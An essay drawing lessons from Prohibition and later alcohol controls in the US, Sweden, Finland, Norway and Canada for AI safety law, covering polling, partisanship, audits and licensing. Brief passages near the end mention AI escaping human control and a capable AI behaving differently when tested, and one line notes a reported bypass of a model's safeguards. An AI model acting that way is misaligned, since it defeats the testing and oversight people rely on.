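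The AI industry's advertising in 2026 was clumsy, but safety advocates shouldn't assume it will stay that way. The AAPA had a large membership and little influence for about eight years. It became effective after du Pont and Raskob gave it professional staff, a research programme and a foothold in one of the parties. It gained most from a second organisation whose members had no liquor to sell. A patient who says that a licensing delay has kept a useful medical system out of hospitals would persuade many more people than an AI company complaining about regulation, and so would a former supporter of the law who thinks it has failed. Some of these complaints would be true, and advocates who had already found and corrected such problems would have a much better answer than the drys did.

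The AI industry's strongest argument may be the public money it brings in. The drys won only after the income tax had freed the federal government from relying on liquor taxes, whereas governments and households now depend more on money from AI each year. Data centres supply more than a third of the local tax revenue of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of them. California relies heavily on income tax from high earners, whose gains often come from technology shares. Anyone whose pension follows the American stock market already has a large share of it invested in the companies that make AI chips and run the data centres.

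A strict AI law would therefore be easier to pass now than after ten more years of growth. It would be most vulnerable during a recession, when legislators would need revenue and AI companies could offer some. Legislators could prepare by broadening the tax base while the economy is strong, or by taxing AI companies in a way that doesn't depend on their building more powerful models. But a crash in AI shares could itself cause the recession. Voters might then blame the industry and want more regulation, just as the liquor trade would have gained little sympathy if it had caused the Depression.

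The moral and economic arguments about AI now mostly favour the same side. People who fear losing control of AI can ally with people who fear losing their jobs or paying more for electricity. Munger and Schaller's account of repeal suggests watching for the point where the two kinds of argument start to conflict. Voters in a town that has funded its schools with data centre taxes for ten years may vote against limiting superintelligence even if they still think it is dangerous.

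### Could AI safety become one party's cause?

The drys committed to one party after a victory. Safety advocates may be tempted to do the same after the 2026 midterms, when Democrats won overwhelmingly and most of the Republicans whom safety groups had backed lost. But those Republicans lost in a wave that had little to do with AI, and their party will probably win back some of the same seats within a few years, so the results are not good evidence that money spent on Republicans is wasted.

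Polls so far suggest that voters have not divided by party on AI safety. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an October survey in which a Republican pollster questioned about 500 likely voters in each state. All ten proposed safety rules won at least 73% support in both states, and government testing of AI before release won 85% in Iowa and 87% in Ohio. Asked to choose between safety measures and fewer rules, Republicans chose safety by 50% to 39% in Iowa and 56% to 38% in Ohio, although they liked AI more than Democrats did. Neither party had much of an advantage on trust. *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes similar agreement in a July survey about a federal AI agency.

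These results are encouraging, with some reservations. Stanciuc notes that the Iowa and Ohio memo doesn't say who paid for the poll. The poll also asked about "reasonable" measures, and that word makes it hard to disagree. Opposition was much higher when respondents had to choose between safety and fewer rules than when they were asked about individual rules, especially among Republicans, nearly two in five of whom preferred fewer rules. Prohibition, too, had divided each party internally before 1928. The parties separated over it when the Democrats nominated Al Smith, and voters' opinions didn't have to change for that to happen. A presidential candidate in 2028 who made AI rules a symbol of the other side could separate the parties over AI in a single campaign.

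American environmentalism shows what can happen when a movement allies itself with one party. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* argues that the later partisan split was not inevitable, because the issue was still bipartisan in the 1980s and remains so in parts of Europe and democratic East Asia. Climate campaigners allied themselves with Al Gore, then a rising Democrat, and put less effort into rising Republicans. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax that exempted favoured industries and did not directly target greenhouse gases. It failed in Congress, and Republicans campaigned against it the next year, when they won the House. In 1997 American negotiators agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty whose approach the Senate had already unanimously rejected.

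Even so, the division was far from complete. In 1995, according to AI Impacts, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism, so environmentalists could have approached others. Instead the movement increasingly took liberal positions on unrelated subjects and endorsed Democrats. Partisanship did not make environmentalism more popular, and it made laws harder to pass. Presidents then made policy by executive action, which their successors could undo. AI Impacts blames fossil fuel companies more than environmentalists, and warns against generalising too much from one movement.

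Much of its advice to AI safety campaigners follows from this. They should build support in both parties, stay out of other disputes, work on local issues where party loyalty is weaker, and avoid proposing badly drafted laws that will lose. The last point could apply to the Sanders–Casar bill, whose definitions critics have attacked. But defeat isn't always harmful. The drys lost the House vote of 1914 and won three years later, partly because the first vote had shown how close they were to winning. The energy tax did more damage because it was unpopular with voters and clearly associated with one party.

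The Anti-Saloon League's history also shows that sticking to one issue does not ensure support from both parties. The League did this more strictly than almost any other American lobby, and it still ended up aligned with one party. When the parties divide on an issue, an organisation that judges candidates only by their position on it ends up favouring one party. AI safety groups would gain some protection by backing sympathetic Republicans in primaries, before there is a nominee to oppose, and by keeping on good terms with Republicans who vote against a particular bill.

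Advocates have a practical reason to seek support from both parties now. President Trump will be in office until January 2029, and passing a law over his veto would take two-thirds of both houses. Democrats don't have that many seats in the Senate, so any federal safety law in the next two years will need Republican votes or a Republican president's signature. A law that both parties had voted for would also be harder for either to campaign against in 2028.

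## Alcohol controls that lasted

After repeal, alcohol sales were more restricted than they had been before the First World War. Within a few years, almost every state had rules on who could sell alcohol, where and at what hours. Many of those rules are still in force and have lasted more than six times as long as Prohibition did.

The Twenty-first Amendment allowed a state to stay dry while its neighbours went wet. Its first section repealed the Eighteenth Amendment, and its second forbade anyone to bring liquor into a state "in violation of the laws thereof". Congress had tried something similar in 1913 with the Webb-Kenyon Act, and the amendment gave the idea constitutional force. Kansas kept its ban until 1948, Oklahoma until 1959 and Mississippi until 1966.

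Many wet states also let their counties vote to ban alcohol sales, and several dozen counties, mostly in the South, still have such bans. One of them, Moore County in Tennessee, is home to the Jack Daniel's distillery, which for decades could not sell bottles to visitors. These bans have probably lasted because residents who want a drink can drive to the next county, so few people feel strongly enough to campaign against the law.

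### A plan for the day after repeal

John D. Rockefeller Jr., who had paid for much of the dry campaign, also paid for a plan to replace Prohibition. In 1933 he commissioned the lawyer Raymond Fosdick and the engineer Albert Scott to study liquor control, according to the Center for Alcohol Policy's *Original Work on State Alcohol Regulation Returns to Circulation*. Their book, *Toward Liquor Control* (1933), blamed most of the harm on the profit that private sellers made from each extra drink. It argued that a state could license sellers and forbid them to promote alcohol, but they would always have a reason to evade the rules. They would also unite against any new restriction and be very hard to remove.

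Fosdick and Scott wanted each state to run its own shops for spirits, fortified wine and strong beer. Clerks would earn a salary and no commission. Private businesses could sell beer of up to 3.2% by weight with a permit, and restaurants could serve natural wine with meals. A board of three, serving overlapping nine-year terms so that no governor could quickly replace them all, would run the system. The board could raise prices to discourage drinking or cut them to undersell bootleggers, and it could close an unwanted shop by signing an order. It could also mail liquor to people in dry areas, since a Norwegian official had told the two men that bootleggers operate even where there is no liquor shop.

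South Carolina had already given state liquor shops a bad name. From the 1890s until 1906 it ran "dispensaries" whose managers earned more when they sold more. Politicians handed out the jobs as rewards, and in the system's last years its board tolerated illegal bars as long as they bought their stock from the state. Fosdick and Scott argued that the managers were private dealers selling for their own profit under a state permit, and that the board supplying them belonged to a political machine.

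About a third of the states adopted some form of government monopoly on alcohol sales, and 17 still have one, though several now control only the wholesale trade. Pennsylvania's governor, Gifford Pinchot, reportedly wanted his state's shops to make buying liquor as inconvenient and expensive as possible. Evidence suggests that such monopolies reduce sales. A 2012 review by Robert Hahn and colleagues found that when places privatised their shops, sales of the affected drinks rose by a median of 44%.

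### Three tiers and the people in the middle

Most states chose licences instead, and nearly all of them split the trade into three tiers. Brewers and distillers sell to wholesalers, wholesalers sell to shops and bars, and only shops and bars sell to the public. Before 1920 a brewer often paid for a saloon's licence and fittings, and the saloonkeeper then had to sell a lot of that brewer's beer to pay off the debt. Gervais (2019) describes how regulators after repeal set out to stop brewers from owning chains of outlets. *History of U.S. Alcohol Regulation*, published by NABCA, the association of monopoly states, lists the same aim and that of ending aggressive selling.

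Separating the tiers largely ended the brewers' hold on bars, but it also created wholesalers whose business exists because the law requires it. They became a powerful lobby in state capitals and won laws that make it difficult for a brewer to drop its distributor. In 2005 the Supreme Court struck down rules in Michigan and New York that let local wineries ship wine to customers but stopped wineries in other states from doing so. In 2019 it struck down a Tennessee law that required anyone opening a liquor shop to have lived in the state for two years. The state's attorney general had doubted that the law was constitutional, and an association of existing retailers had to defend it in court.

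Fosdick and Scott had predicted this kind of entrenchment, and their book warned against a licensed trade. The Center for Alcohol Policy, which reprinted the book, was founded by the beer wholesalers' association, which represents part of that trade.

### Sweden's ration books

Sweden narrowly rejected prohibition in a referendum on 27 August 1922, with 51% voting against it. Nearly 60% of women voted for the ban, and a similar share of men voted against it.

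By then Swedes had an alternative. Ivan Bratt, a Stockholm doctor, had proposed limiting how much each person could buy, and Stockholm tried the idea from 1914. Lenke (1990), in *Svensk alkoholpolitik i historiskt perspektiv*, judges that this compromise probably decided the referendum. Under the national system that followed, adults other than married women had a ration book, the *motbok*, and could buy between one and four litres of spirits a month. Officials set each person's limit by marital status, social position and reputation, and could cut it after an arrest for drunkenness.

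When Bratt resigned as head of the national liquor company, Time reported that consumption and drunkenness arrests had both roughly halved in fifteen years. Willner's *The Impact of Alcohol Consumption on Excess Male Mortality* compares the years 1911–1916 with the 1920s and finds that deaths from chronic liver inflammation fell by 40% among middle-aged men and by only 10% among women, who drank much less. But Denmark reached an even lower level of drinking through very high taxes, without rationing. The fall in total consumption is therefore poor evidence that the ration books worked.

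Norström explains in *Konsumtionsfördelning och alkoholskador* that Sweden's ration books particularly affected the heaviest drinkers. Spirits were fairly cheap up to the limit of the ration, but anyone who wanted more had to pay much higher restaurant or black-market prices. Sweden abolished the books in October 1955 and then raised taxes, and by 1958 spirits cost over 40% more. Moderate drinkers therefore paid more, but heavy drinkers paid less because they no longer needed the black market.

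Between 1954 and 1980, Swedes' average alcohol consumption rose by 34%, while men's death rate from cirrhosis tripled. Norström modelled what would have happened if drinking had stayed as evenly spread as it was under rationing, and attributes most or all of the exceptional rise in deaths to the change in how drinking was distributed. The model relies on data from other countries to link drinking with deaths, and Swedish life changed in many other ways during those years. But no other country with a similar increase in drinking had nearly as large an increase in cirrhosis deaths.

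Sweden's rationing system worked well on heavy drinkers but lasted only about 35 years, and the temperance movement helped to end it. Many of the movement's members had never forgiven Bratt for opposing prohibition in the 1922 referendum. They also argued that people bought their full ration so as not to waste it. Finland had a milder system, a liquor card without Sweden's monthly rations based on class and sex. *Righteousness or the right to drink* compares the two countries' debates in the 1950s and suggests that Sweden's strictness had created more pressure for change. When Sweden abolished its ration books, consumption jumped and drunkenness offences doubled, but nothing similar happened when Finland loosened its controls.

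Sweden kept its state alcohol shops, which merged in 1955 into Systembolaget. It still has the exclusive right to sell the public drinks stronger than 3.5% alcohol. *Estimating the public health impact of disbanding a government alcohol monopoly* forecasts that replacing it with private specialist shops would raise drinking by a fifth and cause 763 more deaths a year. The forecast number of deaths depends on the assumed rise in drinking.

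### From bans to state shops

| Place | Ban on spirits | How the ban ended | State shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1916–1927 | 1926 referendum, 56% against the ban | From 1922, at first for wine |
| Finland | 1919–1932 | 1931 referendum, over 70% for repeal | From 1932 |
| Ontario | 1916–1927 | 1926 election | From 1927 |

Norway's ban began as a wartime measure for Christmas 1916. *Would a doctor really endeavour to refuse a patient his cognac* (2012), an article in the Norwegian medical association's journal, describes how the government kept extending it until parliament made it permanent in 1921. France, Spain and Portugal bought Norwegian fish and wanted to sell wine in return. The Local's *Vinmonopolet* (2021) reports that Norway set up a state-controlled company, Vinmonopolet, in 1922 after talks with French exporters. Some defenders of the ban have blamed its failure on this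 foreign pressure, but *Norwegian Alcohol Prohibition; A Failure* (Johansen, 2013) argues that organised crime and dubious police methods also undermined it at home. When voters rejected the ban, the government already had a company that could take over the sale of spirits.

Finland's ban covered nearly all alcohol. According to Finnish Customs, smugglers kept ships full of spirits outside territorial waters and ran the cargo ashore in fast motorboats. The Nordic Welfare Centre's *Between prohibition and World War II* reports that Finns kept drinking but switched from beer and wine to spirits. After the referendum, parliament repealed the ban by 120 votes to 45. The state company opened its first 48 shops on 5 April 1932, according to Alko's *5-4-3-2-1-0*.

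Drinking in Finland then doubled, from 1.4 litres of pure alcohol per person in 1952 to 2.9 in 1968, while the monopoly remained in place. In 1969 the state let more than 17,000 grocers sell medium-strength beer, and consumption rose by almost half within a year. The company also had conflicting aims. Beauchamp, an American public health researcher who studied it in the 1970s, found that it was supposed to limit drinking but also supplied almost 8% of state revenue.

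Alko still has its monopoly on wine and spirits, but governments have narrowed it over the years. Demokraatti's *Alkosta saa viinaa myös sunnuntaina 5. heinäkuuta alkaen* (2026) reports that parliament voted 98 to 77 in June 2026 to allow home delivery of alcohol. Some Alko shops now open on Sundays. Timbro, a free-market think tank that wants Sweden to follow Finland, argues in *Skål på finska* (2026) that earlier liberalisation did not increase drinking or deaths as critics had feared. But Finns had already been drinking less for years before the latest changes.

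Eight of Canada's nine provinces had government liquor shops by 1933. Ontario at first required customers to buy a permit, in which clerks recorded every purchase. Alberta sold its shops in 1993 but kept control of the wholesale trade and the revenue, and the number of private shops grew. So a government can earn money from alcohol without owning the shops, which weakens one reason for keeping them.

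### Mothers Against Drunk Driving

According to the Institute of Alcohol Studies, a British body with roots in the temperance movement, temperance lost its urgency after 1933, and alcohol control became a serious concern again only in the 1970s, when researchers began to treat it as a public health issue. The most successful American campaign of the following years was against drunk driving.

In May 1980 a drunk driver killed 13-year-old Cari Lightner as she walked along a road in Fair Oaks, California. He had several previous convictions and was out on bail after another hit-and-run. Her mother, Candace Lightner, founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) that year. Its members showed legislators photographs of their children and sat in courtrooms to watch how judges sentenced drunk drivers. They didn't ask adults to stop drinking, so legislators who drank could support them without hypocrisy.

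In 1984 Mothers Against Drunk Driving helped win the National Minimum Drinking Age Act. The Twenty-first Amendment had left alcohol largely to the states, so instead of setting a drinking age itself, Congress withheld 5% of federal highway money, and later 10%, from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. President Reagan had objected to the idea as interference with the states but signed the bill. Every state had complied by 1988.

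Federal officials had counted fatal crashes the same way since 1975, so anyone could check the results. In 1982, 21,113 people died in crashes involving a driver whose blood alcohol was at least 0.08%. By 2011 the number had fallen to 9,865, though it was back up to 12,429 in 2023. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that minimum drinking age laws saved about 32,000 lives between 1975 and 2017.

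Critics doubt how much of this the law explains. Cars became safer over the same period, more people wore seat belts, and drunk-driving deaths also fell in Canada, where people can drink at 18 or 19. In 2009, Jeffrey Miron and Elina Tetelbaum found that the higher age saved lives mainly in states that had adopted it by choice before 1984, and had little effect in states that Congress had pushed into it. The same year, Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin found that deaths jump by about 9% just after people turn 21. Legal access to alcohol clearly kills some young adults, but a lower drinking age might only move the jump to an earlier birthday, so the result doesn't settle whether 21 is better than 18.

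In 2008 more than a hundred college presidents called for a new debate on the drinking age, arguing that it had pushed student drinking into private rooms. Lightner had left MADD in 1985 and later called it "neo-prohibitionist". By then the group had moved from targeting repeat offenders to seeking lower alcohol limits for all drivers, which affect many more ordinary drinkers. The drinking age has survived these criticisms.

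### Why these rules lasted

Most of the lasting systems let officials adjust them without a political fight. A board that can change a price or close a shop can correct a mistake before it becomes a scandal, whereas Wayne Wheeler's 0.5% limit stayed fixed while support for it fell. But South Carolina's board also had wide discretion, and used it to favor politicians' friends. The drinking age of 21 has lasted more than forty years even though no official can adjust it. Discretion helps if officials are reasonably independent, and a simple rule can last without it when most voters agree with the rule.

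Money also protects these systems. In 1936 Pennsylvania put a temporary 10% tax on liquor to help Johnstown recover from a flood. The town recovered long ago, but the state still collects the tax, now at 18%. Revenue isn't always enough, since the federal government relied heavily on alcohol taxes before the First World War and Prohibition still closed the saloons. Businesses can also turn against a system, as Costco did in 2011 when it spent around $22 million on a ballot campaign that ended Washington State's liquor monopoly. A rule that lasts because a business profits from it may no longer benefit the public, as with the Tennessee retailers.

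Tolerating ordinary use may be the most important of the three features, because it leaves most people with no reason to fight the law. Yet Bratt's ration books allowed ordinary drinking and still became hated, because people minded officials judging their characters. The American drinking age forbids something that millions of 19-year-olds do, and it has lasted partly because they are a small share of voters and age out of the rule within three years.

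These cases are a biased sample, since historians remember the systems that survived. Several states that passed prohibition laws in the 1850s replaced them with licensing, and local bans replaced many of those systems a few decades later.

### Audits, licences and review before release

In June 2026 Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, AI advisers to the Trump and Biden White Houses respectively, called on Congress to "mandate audits of A.I. developers' safety claims and processes". Independent expert bodies would do the audits under government supervision. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* calls the proposal regulatory capture on Anthropic's behalf. It points out that Buchanan advises Anthropic and that most people qualified to audit a leading developer have worked for one or depend on its money.

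Exempting small companies would keep the cost of audits from shutting out start-ups. The shortage of independent auditors is harder to fix, but the history of alcohol control suggests where to start. If developers chose and paid their auditors, the auditors' income would depend on pleasing the wrong people, as the income of South Carolina's dispensers did. Congress could instead have a public body assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. It could also forbid auditors to hold shares in the companies they inspect, much as the three-tier laws forbid brewers to own bars.

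Audits are well suited to last because they don't restrict ordinary users and officials can update the tests as models change. Auditing firms would also have a financial reason to defend the law. But they might keep defending it after the tests had become useless, as alcohol wholesalers defend rules that no longer serve drinkers.

Licensing would give officials more power, but Fosdick and Scott warned that a trade is harder to control once it exists. They urged states to act in 1933 because there were no legal sellers yet to displace. An AI licensing agency would have to refuse permission to companies worth more than a trillion dollars, some of whose shareholders are voters' pension funds. Refusing would be easier before a company had spent billions on a model than after, so a licence to begin training should be more likely to last than a licence to sell.

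The United States already has a kind of pre-release review for AI models, though no law requires it. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each negotiated with several federal agencies in the summer of 2026 before releasing their strongest models. The June restrictions on foreign access to an Anthropic model came after Amazon reported a way around the model's safeguards. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework by 1 August.

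This arrangement is flexible, but little protects it. President Trump cancelled the reporting rules that President Biden had created by executive order, and the next president could cancel Trump's. The federal centre that tests models had a budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress thought it needed $84 million. A statute could give such a body a steady income and fix its directors' terms, as Fosdick and Scott proposed for their liquor boards. But fixed terms offer less protection than they did in 1933, because Trump has dismissed members of several agencies that Congress meant to be independent.

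Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a mandatory version in September 2025. Their bill would require developers to put advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, and would fine those who didn't at least $1 million a day. Like the other bills, it had not become law by December 2026.

### When there is no second try

Alcohol regulators can learn from their mistakes because the mistakes are survivable. Sweden allowed grocers to sell medium-strength beer in 1965, found that teenagers were drinking a lot of it, and took it out of the shops in 1977. Some young Swedes were harmed in those twelve years, but Sweden could still reverse the policy. Advocates who fear superintelligence argue that their problem is different because nobody will be able to tighten the rules if a system escapes human control for good, so a regulator who waits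 for deaths before acting would be too late the first time.

Invented numbers can illustrate the stakes of choosing between a mild rule that lasts and a strict one that doesn't. If the chance of catastrophe without regulation is 5% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 20 years is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

| Policy over 20 years | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No rule, 5% risk each year | 36% |
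| Lasting mild rule, 2.5% each year | 60% |
| Strict ban, 0.5% each year for 10 years, then 5% again | 57% |
| Strict ban for 10 years, then 2% because researchers used the time well | 78% |

On these numbers, the mild rule slightly beats a ban that collapses and leaves nothing behind, but the ban does much better if people use the ten years to make the technology safer. Other assumptions can also reverse the order. If the danger is concentrated in the next few years, as many advocates believe, even a short-lived ban is worth much more. Mild rules that do nothing to reduce the risk of losing control won't help with that risk, even if they last a century.

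Nuclear inspectors study failed valves and power cuts to find weaknesses before they cause a meltdown. AI inspectors could study failed safeguards in the same way, but only up to a point, because a capable AI, unlike a valve, might behave differently when it is being tested.

A strict limit can also be adjustable. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals let governments speed up its production cuts by a two-thirds vote, without requiring each country to ratify a new treaty. They did so several times as evidence of the damage grew, and production of the main chemicals eventually almost stopped. The treaty had an advantage that an AI agreement would lack, because DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell the substitutes, while no AI company has a safer product to sell in place of superintelligence.
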